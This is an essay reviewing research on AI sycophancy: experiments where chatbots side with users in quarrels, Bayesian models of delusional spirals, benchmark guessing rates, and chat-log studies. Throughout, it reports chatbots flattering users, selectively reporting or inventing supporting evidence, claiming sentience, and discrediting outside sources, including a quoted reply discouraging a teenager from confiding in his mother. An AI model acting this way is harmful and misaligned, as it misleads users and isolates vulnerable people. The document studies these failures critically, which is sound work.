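The study's headline result is that models affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and such a gap is much larger than the wording suggests. Its size also depends heavily on the comparison chosen. On the Reddit posts the human rate is zero by design, because the researchers left out every post where the forum took the poster's side. Reddit voters are also strangers with their own norms, and a friend might well have been kinder about the trash. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgments from paid online workers, which addresses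 the concern about Reddit's norms, but those workers were strangers too. The figures do show that the models approved of a great deal that a crowd of disinterested people had condemned.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of this approval. In the first two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that had been instructed either to side with them or not.

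People who got approval in the live chat rated themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right than people who got criticism, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize, make amends or change. For imagined quarrels, these differences were larger, at 43 to 62 percent and 21 to 28 percent respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approval. People also rated the approving replies as 9 to 15 percent better, trusted the approving model 6 to 9 percent more, and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it.

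Every participant got either approval or criticism, so the experiments cannot show whether approval raised people's confidence or criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. This limitation matters less for the question of authority. People's view of their own conduct depended on which verdict they happened to get, so they were not simply ignoring criticism.

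The results on objectivity are more mixed. Participants who thought their adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval, and many described the approving model as fair or honest when it had only echoed them. But an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that participants mentioned objectivity at similar rates, 7 percent for the approving model and 8 percent for the critical one. So the approving model seemed about as objective as the critical one, despite its bias.

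*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. Even though participants saw them as biased, the disagreeing chatbots made their attitudes less extreme and less certain.

### Which flattery works

Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone made no difference to how far a reply changed people's judgments of the quarrel. An experiment from the University of Florida and Stony Brook University looked more closely at manner. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced overview. It then either came round to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it did so either with frequent praise or in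 a neutral manner. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Came round to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People became suspicious when the chatbot both praised them and shifted its opinion toward theirs. One participant compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. When the chatbot shifted its opinion without praising people, it seemed more authentic than when it kept presenting both sides. One man in that group noticed the agreement but attributed it to his arguments rather than to programming, since he thought he had been "making good points".

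The effects are small. The combination of manner and stance accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in authenticity, and participants barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and friendliness against 4.81 for the neutral one. Sun and Wang infer the effect on trust from a statistical model in which it operates through authenticity, but they do not report that trust itself differed across the four groups. Participants' attitudes to driverless cars did not shift overall either.

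Flattery works best when the recipient can mistake it for an assessment, since open praise makes people wonder what the flatterer wants. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognize excessive flattery but that quiet shifts of opinion are much harder to detect. Everyday sycophancy may be even harder to notice. Sun and Wang's chatbot stated a balanced position before abandoning it, whereas an ordinary assistant has usually said nothing about a quarrel until the user gives her side, so there is no earlier position for her to compare its answer with.

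Other studies suggest that people recognize obvious flattery but miss subtler flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)*, participants who answered a questionnaire about sycophancy easily distinguished chatbots built to be very sycophantic from ones built to be hardly sycophantic at all. But most of the 24 people in *Invisible Saboteurs (2025)*, who worked on a technical problem with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, could not tell which was which. Some noticed slight differences and attributed them to things like formatting. Even people who become suspicious may still be swayed, if Chan and Sengupta are right that a favourable impression survives the suspicion.

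### Influence without trust

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat. The more explicit banners, which warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong, made people trust it less and see it as less objective. But these warnings did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. If flattery influenced people by making them trust the source, lowering their trust should have lowered the influence.

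This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the warnings lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if the replies influenced people only through trust, such a small drop would have changed their judgments too little to detect easily. But Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied who participants were told had written a reply. Participants trusted the same reply more when it was attributed to a human than when it was labeled as AI, but it influenced them no more.

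The replies may persuade through what they leave out. In the experiments on political topics, one-sided facts made people more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. Likewise, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even an ideal reasoner grows more confident without getting closer to the truth if the examples it receives depend on what it already believes. When 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help, an unmodified model inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

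Flattery poses a problem for Lackey's advice to treat experts as advisors and weigh what they say. A user can weigh every argument in a reply and still go wrong if the assistant chose only arguments on her side. She has deferred to the assistant on whether the selection was fair, perhaps without realizing it.

### What happens over several weeks

Liking may matter more for whether people come back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, whose replies a second model had stripped of approving language. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better understood than users of the neutral one and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also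 became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral assistant.

Users of the flattering assistant were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. In a separate study by the same research group, people rated the two assistants about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. Feeling understood accounted for more than half of the shift toward the assistant as a source of advice. Lofland and Stark saw something similar among Moon's followers, who grew attached to members before they accepted the doctrine. A person can start to consult a source before her friends because it is pleasant to talk to, without ever concluding that it knows more than they do.

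Comparison with a neutral assistant also suggests some caution about the findings on quarrels. In a further study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person in the quarrel more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but part of the effect they found may have come from the criticism that their comparison group received.

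People seem to like flattery only up to a point. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic model even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The results of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap (2026)* fit this pattern. Users were less satisfied with an objective persona and felt less respected by it, but they rated an ordinary assistant no differently from deliberately sycophantic ones. Ordinary assistants may already flatter people about as much as people like.

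Whether experience protects people is less clear. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI moved people further from their initial leanings if they used such tools at least weekly, which may mean that practice teaches users to discount one-sided arguments. Yet over the three weeks of the longer trial, users of the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. People may learn to discount an assistant's arguments sooner than its sympathy, which would explain both results, but neither study tested this.

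## How agreement and past success are mistaken for reliability

Someone immune to flattery could still come to trust an assistant because it agreed with her. People often can't check a source directly, so they compare what it tells them with what they already believe. A stranger who says that Paris is the capital of France seems better informed than one who says it is Lyon. This is a sensible way to judge a source, but it fails when the source agrees for some reason other than being right.

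### Why agreement is evidence

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents an economic theory of slanted news. In the theory, readers follow the rules of probability but don't know how good a given newspaper is, so when a report fits what they expected, they conclude that the paper is probably better than they had thought. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward its readers' opinions. It may even hold back evidence it believes to be true, according to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*. The slant can appear even when it leaves everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

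A small calculation shows how strong the inference from agreement can be. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of some kind, a user is right 80 percent of the time and a reliable source is right 90 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Suppose a reliable source agrees with a user 74 percent of the time, while a source that answers by flipping a coin agrees with her half the time. Each agreement then favors the reliable source by 0.74 to 0.5, or 1.48 to 1. Ten agreements in a row favor it by 1.48 to the tenth power, or about 50 to 1. If she initially thought the two kinds of source equally likely, she should now be about 98 percent sure that hers is reliable, even though she has not checked any of its answers.

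But a source that always agrees would have produced the same ten agreements. Suppose she gives that possibility a 5 percent chance at the start and splits the rest equally between the other two:

| Agreements in a row | Reliable | Coin-flipper | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| 8 | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| 10 | 32% | under 1% | 68% |

The early agreements raise her confidence in the source, mostly by making it less likely that the source is the coin-flipper. After four agreements, her confidence starts to fall, because a reliable source would contradict her on about a quarter of the questions, and a long run without contradiction should make her suspicious.

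A flatterer that sometimes disagrees is much harder to detect than one that always agrees. Suppose it agrees 90 percent of the time, regardless of the truth, and the user sees nine agreements and one disagreement. She should then put the probability that her source is a flatterer at only 18 percent, and the probability that it is reliable at 77 percent. An assistant that occasionally objects to a detail may gain more trust than one that never objects.

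The calculation also depends on how good her own judgment is. If she is right only half the time, a reliable source agrees with her as often as a coin-flipper does, so agreement gives her no evidence that the source is reliable. If she is badly misled about a subject and right only 20 percent of the time, a reliable source agrees with her on just 26 percent of questions, and each agreement is evidence against the source. She will count it in the source's favor because she doesn't know that she is misled. Lackey's cult member, who judges the group's teachings by beliefs that the group supplied, has the same problem.

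Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of what happened. The woman with the web shop gets such evidence about her code but not about her marriage, so flattery would lower the assistant's standing with her only on the code.

She could also conceal her opinion, since the agent can't side with an opinion it can't detect. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* suggests asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with an obvious slant, to see whether the answer changes. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong. Neutral wording is easy for a question about a tax rule, but her account of a quarrel will favor her even if she leaves out her conclusion.

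### An ideal reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

These calculations treat the user's opinions as fixed. In a real conversation, the assistant's replies change her opinion, and she then tells the assistant the new one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop to explain delusional spirals, long conversations in which user and chatbot confirm each other until the user is confident of something false. The term is not a clinical diagnosis. The paper cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, including those of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

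In the model, a user is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, which work like the day's headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
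3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

She assumes at first that the chatbot is always impartial. Her odds that vaccines are dangerous therefore change as follows:

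$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{safe})}$$

She starts at even odds. Each report that points to danger multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report that points to safety divides them by 1.5. Once the reports of danger outnumber the reports of safety by twelve, she is more than 99 percent sure of the falsehood, the level Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic.

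The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users reached the catastrophic level. Significantly more did at a sycophancy rate of 10 percent. At 100 percent, half of them did, and the other half ended up believing the truth. The chatbot's reports at that rate didn't depend on the truth at all, so users in both groups had equally bad reasons for their final beliefs, which depended on the opinions they happened to express early on.

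A chatbot can also mislead people just by being wrong, so the researchers simulated one that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more at every rate above zero. Random errors partly cancel out because they push a user in both directions, whereas sycophantic errors push her the way she already leans.

### Selected truths and suspicious users

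Chandra and colleagues then tried a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. Fewer users spiraled, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10 percent.

In the model, a chatbot that reports only true evidence can still mislead by choosing which evidence to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports her. A fully sycophantic chatbot will report a supporting piece whenever there is one, while an impartial one would do so only 40 percent of the time. Once she is more than about 71 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, the fully sycophantic chatbot's reports are more likely to strengthen her false belief than to weaken it. If the chatbot had ten pieces of evidence to choose from, it could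 find a true one that supported her more than 99 percent of the time. Most real subjects offer far more than ten facts, so the two-piece version probably understates how much an assistant can mislead by selection alone.

The researchers also tested an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, starts out treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and estimates the real one as she goes. Spirals were much rarer than without the warning. When the rate was high, she noticed that the chatbot's reports followed her opinions and stopped learning from them, so her confidence stayed close to 50 percent. She did worst with moderately sycophantic chatbots, because occasional disagreement makes flattery harder to detect. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 percent, and became less common from 60 percent upward.

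A truthful but selective chatbot also put a suspicious user at some risk, which was significantly above the baseline at rates of 20 percent and higher. She was more vulnerable to this chatbot than to one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do.

The paper's title makes these results sound more alike than they are. The unsuspecting user reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption that perfect reasoning can't correct. The suspicious user's assumptions allow for the chatbot she is actually talking to, which limits how often she can be misled. Someone who starts at even odds and reasons correctly, with an accurate picture of how her evidence arises, will reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood at most one time in 99. So the suspicious user's risk, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers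 possible, can't be much more than 1 percent.

Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that small risks matter at this scale, quoting OpenAI head Sam Altman's point that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people. But most of the danger in their model arises when the user never considers that the source might be a flatterer.

Real people may benefit less from a warning than the ideal user, who discounts a suspicious reply by exactly the right amount. A real user may notice the flattery and still remember the arguments. Both Torres and Brooks came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them, and both kept spiraling. In experiments by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, explicit warnings lowered people's trust without reliably changing their judgments.

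### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is other sources of information. The user's only evidence comes from the chatbot, while a real person can talk to a doctor, read a newspaper or see how a vaccinated friend is doing. A little extra reading would not correct the unsuspecting user's false belief, though, because an impartial fact in this model points to the truth only slightly more often than away from it. She would need five such facts, on average, to offset one false confirmation. To change her mind, she would need decisive evidence, like the shop going down, or a source she trusts more than the chatbot.

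The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* names two more limits. The model reduces a complicated belief to a single yes-or-no question, and it cannot show how often spirals happen to real people. The simulated user also never asks for the other side's best argument and never gets bored and leaves.

Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well people could resist. That seems wrong for the unsuspecting version, which takes every report at face value, because a person who pays little attention to chatbots could easily do better. A model in which users take slanted reports at face value would also fail to predict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an AI favoring each person's own side brought opposing choices closer together. Their finding shows that a slanted source need not start a spiral,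 but the chats were short and concerned ordinary decisions, so it doesn't establish that long conversations are safe.

*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* goes too far in calling the spiral "structurally guaranteed" however skeptical the user is at first. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a totally sycophantic chatbot misled only half of the unsuspecting users, and there were fewer spirals when users started with more confidence in the truth. The model establishes that flattery can cause a spiral even when the user is neither stupid nor ill, but not that flattery usually will.

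### The amplification spiral

In June 2026, psychiatrists from King's College London and a German university published a broader account, which they call the amplification spiral. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes three features of chatbots that work together: they mirror the way a user speaks, produce highly personalized replies, and avoid contradicting her. The Bayesian model includes only the last feature.

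Mirroring builds rapport between people, and the psychiatrists think it can do the same between a person and a chatbot. Personalized replies also give the user the impression that the chatbot thinks the way she does, which makes its agreement look like better evidence than it is. The calculations about agreement rest on the assumption that the source's mistakes are independent of the user's. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, an assistant that answers in her vocabulary and draws on her history and theories is not independent, but it may seem like a second mind that has reached the same conclusion.

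Unlike the Bayesian model, the amplification account also covers how a new belief forms. The model's simulated user only becomes more or less certain of a claim that was present from the start. But Torres began with office tasks, and few people start a conversation already half-believing that the universe is false. On the psychiatrists' account, the chatbot helps to build the belief. It can supply a detail, the user can adopt it, and the next reply can treat it as settled.

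According to Dupré, the authors say this is still a hypothesis. They drew on existing research, including a review of chat logs from people who said that such spirals had harmed them. Such logs can show what a spiral contains, but mirroring and personal detail may be just as common in harmless conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not make replies more persuasive, which is slight evidence against the idea that manner matters. However, warmth is different from mirroring, and they tested a few turns about a quarrel, not weeks of conversation. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary the three features separately.

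The psychiatrists also point to factors in the users themselves, such as existing mental illness or ordinary confirmation bias. They want clinicians to ask patients with unusual beliefs whether they have told a chatbot things they have told no one else. A patient who has done this has no second opinion to compare with the chatbot's.

### From working code to a marriage

Torres's office tasks may have helped lead him to trust the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical article, describes a cycle that often starts with ordinary use for work, education or entertainment. The chatbot is helpful, the user comes to see it as competent, and the conversation may then move to personal, philosophical or health-related subjects. It adds that the influence could run the other way, with people who are already vulnerable using chatbots more intensively.

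*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* examines people's own accounts of such episodes. Participants had often worked with a chatbot on something complex, such as a technical project or a sweeping theory, while it strongly validated them. This sometimes made the chatbot an "intellectual authority" for them. Because the study concerns people whose conversations went wrong, it cannot show how many others get help with a technical project without giving the chatbot's opinions special weight.

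People can reasonably carry some trust from one subject to another. A mechanic who is careful with brakes is probably careful with the bill, and an assistant that understands a long, confusing error message can probably follow a long, confusing story about a marriage.

But the assistant's eight months of fixing the woman's code, though good evidence of its skill, are almost no evidence of its candor, which is what she most needs when she asks about her own conduct. Flattery doesn't affect whether code runs, so an assistant that flattered her about everything could still have fixed every bug.

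The record may also make her worse at noticing flattery. Suppose that, because of the code, she starts the conversation about her marriage 90 percent sure that the assistant is reliable on the subject, with a 9 percent chance that it is a coin-flipper and a 1 percent chance that it is a flatterer. After ten agreements in a row, she is still 81 percent sure that it is reliable and sees only an 18 percent chance that it is a flatterer. For someone who started with more suspicion, the same ten replies made a flatterer 68 percent likely.

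One good quality can influence how people judge a person's other qualities. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found that when army officers rated their subordinates on separate qualities, such as physique, intelligence and leadership, the ratings were far too closely correlated. Thorndike called this a halo. The officers knew the people they rated and could observe these qualities to some extent. A user who has only seen an assistant fix code has even less evidence for judging how well it understands her husband's motives.

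Success also makes people check less, even within a single task. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated system, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

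None of this research tested whether people who trust an assistant's code go on to trust its views about their partners. The halo and automation studies make this plausible, and the accounts of spirals suggest that it happens to some people. An experimenter could find out how often it happens by having an assistant solve a technical problem for one group, fail to solve it for another, and then give both groups the same personal advice.

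### Confident answers and guesses

An assistant's confidence could help users tell its good answers from its bad ones if it sounded sure only when it had reason to be. People take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but they can learn when it misleads them. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that people believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that the witness had made a mistake. A witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail then lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it. People can adjust their trust in this way only if someone discovers the mistake.

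Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about subjects including law, health, business and software. The firm takes all of a model's responses that weren't correct, which include partial answers and admissions of not knowing, and calculates the share that were wrong answers. It calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

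Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported guessing rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A high guessing rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12 percent. That is 57 percent of the questions it didn't get right. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for other models:

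| Model | Correct, of all questions | Guessing rate | Correct, when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 96% |

Fable answers the most questions correctly, but when Argon gives an answer, it is more likely to be right. A user who sees only their answers might reasonably prefer either model. But if she learned from Argon that a straight answer is nearly always right, she would be wrong to assume the same of Opus 5.5. Answering many questions correctly is also a separate ability from declining to guess, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest guessing rate.

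These questions are hard and test recall, so the figures don't measure how often an assistant is wrong in everyday use, where it can often look things up. Models have also improved. When Artificial Analysis launched the test a year earlier, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

A user's sense of when to believe an assistant can also go out of date, because someone who has used one assistant for eight months may have been learning how several different models behave. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, but its guessing rate was 11 percent, compared with Argon's 4 percent. In October, GPT-6 Astra guessed on 50 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and in November its successor guessed on 59 percent.

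## How being told one is special cuts a person off from other sources

A friend, a doctor or a rival chatbot can often correct a user who has misjudged an assistant. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, believed he had made a mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. He already used Google's Gemini for work, but turned to it only toward the end of the three-week episode, as Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) recount in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT kept telling him he was special.

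Messages that tell a user she is special make up to three claims. One is that she has special status, as in "you see what others miss". Another is that she knows something hardly anyone else does, such as a discovery or a secret. The last is that outsiders are too conventional or too compromised to judge what she knows.

Only the last claim is about other sources, but the other two make it easier to accept. If a woman believes she sees what others miss, she will expect other people not to see it, so when her brother finds nothing in her theory, his reaction seems to confirm the compliment.

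### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways of losing touch with other sources. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all excellent professors of aesthetics might hear all about new opera but not notice the country sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people may hear outside voices but have already learned to distrust them. A community can have features of both.

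Hearing the missing voices can burst a bubble, but it may do nothing to an echo chamber. Suppose a user thinks her theory is as likely to be right as wrong, and shows it to a mathematician. She expects mathematicians to reject 90 percent of wrong theories and 10 percent of right ones. If this one rejects hers, her odds of being right should change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{rejection} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{rejection} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9}$$

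and her confidence should fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. Now suppose a chatbot has already persuaded her that mathematicians dismiss real breakthroughs by amateurs, so that they would reject a right theory 90 percent of the time too. The factor becomes 0.9/0.9, or 1, and her confidence stays at 50 percent however many mathematicians she asks. Criticism that she expects whatever the truth carries no more weight than the agreement of a guru's slavish followers.

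Nguyen calls this evidential preemption, a term borrowed from the philosopher Endre Begby. Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and warns that outsiders will deny it. When they do, Nguyen argues, the followers have some reason to trust the leader more, because the prediction came true. That reason seems weak, since outsiders would deny the ghosts whether or not they existed. But a follower who overlooks this will trust the leader more each time an outsider disagrees.

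Something similar happened on an online forum whose members believed that a pizza restaurant housed a child trafficking ring. One member, Edgar Welch, went to the restaurant with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other members concluded that he was a paid actor.

Distrusting outsiders is sometimes correct. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise would have been right to distrust most people. An echo chamber is faulty because its members distrust outsiders simply for being outsiders. A user with an unusual theory could test herself by asking whether anyone's rejection of it would make her less confident.

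Nguyen's echo chambers are communities, and Nguyen suspects that somebody usually builds or maintains them to gain power. In a conversation with a chatbot, a compliment that explains why other people disagree can have the same effect, even if nobody intended it to.

### What 19 chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined what chatbots wrote in conversations that went badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Where the logs identify the model, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

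The researchers advertised a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and obtained more logs through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants. The researchers then excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions.

After reading samples, the researchers settled on 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message against the codes. To check its scores, the researchers labeled 560 messages by hand, with three people judging each one. The model matched the majority 78 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the researchers was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only slightly below their agreement with one another, which was 0.61.

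The accuracy varied widely by code. The middle column below gives the share of the chatbot's messages that the model flagged, averaged across participants, and the last column gives the result of the hand check.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
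| Expressed a friendly bond with the user | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

One of the messages that ascribed grand significance was "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." If the hand check is typical, the true share of such messages is closer to 12 percent than 37.5 percent, though 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. People also disagreed about which messages counted. The figure for sentience is much more reliable, and the same correction would lower it only to about 20 percent.

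Chatbots told these users that they were special far more often than they explained away contrary evidence. That suggests bubbles more than echo chambers, but frequency is a poor guide because one convincing explanation of why critics can't be trusted may lead a user to dismiss every later criticism. One participant brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

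After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. After a claim of sentience, it was apparently more than 50 percent longer.

These figures show little more than that affectionate messages are more common in long conversations, perhaps because people become affectionate after talking for a long time. They don't show that affection kept people talking. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation is followed by 500 more, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation is followed by ten. Users also started some of the romantic exchanges. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages.

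The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that any of this behavior is distinctive of harmful conversations. Chatbots may call ordinary business plans historic just as often to users who dismiss the praise and carry on. The study also can't show how common such spirals are, or that the messages caused them. Lofland and Stark's model of conversion had the same weakness. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these participants and can't distinguish delusional conversations from others.

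### The lone hero and the loyal helper

A chatbot can discredit outsiders without attacking them, by giving the user a role in a story where outsiders' disbelief is part of the plot. Roine and colleagues, narrative researchers at the University of Bergen, read chat transcripts much as a critic would read fiction and describe a pattern they call affirmative narration. The chatbot plays a character the user can trust, draws on a familiar type of story, and gives the user a role that both flatters and isolates them. Improvising actors accept each other's ideas and develop them partly through conflict, but the chatbot only accepts and elaborates, a principle Roine and colleagues call "yes, and yes".

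Whenever Brooks wanted a reality check, ChatGPT introduced a new story. When he doubted that someone who had not finished high school could make such a discovery, it cited Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci as counterexamples. When he asked about practical uses, it told him the discovery could break standard encryption and that he must urgently warn people. After government agencies and security companies did not react, it said that at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

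A person would normally take an agency's silence to mean that his warning was not worth answering, but the hero of a conspiracy thriller takes it as a sign that he is close to the truth. That role also left Brooks with only one ally, the chatbot, which he had named Lawrence.

Complaints in two lawsuits against OpenAI describe more direct isolation. Adam Raine, who was 16, told ChatGPT that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, and it replied that it was "wise to avoid opening up to your mother". It told Zane Shamblin, who was 23, that he did not have to answer his parents' messages. Both died by suicide. Roine and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers chose these excerpts to support their case, so the excerpts can't show how often ChatGPT encouraged either user to talk to someone. Roine and colleagues also say that the same narrative mechanisms are present in all chatbot conversations,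 but a few extreme cases can't establish that.

Brooks broke free after consulting Gemini, which told him that he had seen how well a language model can produce convincing but false narratives. On Nguyen's account, hearing from a new source should free someone from a bubble but not from an echo chamber. Lawrence had told Brooks why officials would ignore him, but had apparently given him no reason to distrust another chatbot. He therefore seems to have been in an echo chamber with respect to officials but in a bubble with respect to Gemini.

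### A delusion shared with software

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot adapts to it, and its reply seems like independent confirmation. The user then writes something more suspicious, and the chatbot adapts again.

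This account describes a loop like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model, except that the exchanges strengthen the user's attachment to the chatbot as well as her belief. She may then spend less time with other people, and so have fewer chances to test her beliefs against their reactions. Dohnány and colleagues think socially anxious people may be especially at risk, because a chatbot never rejects them and has no needs of its own.

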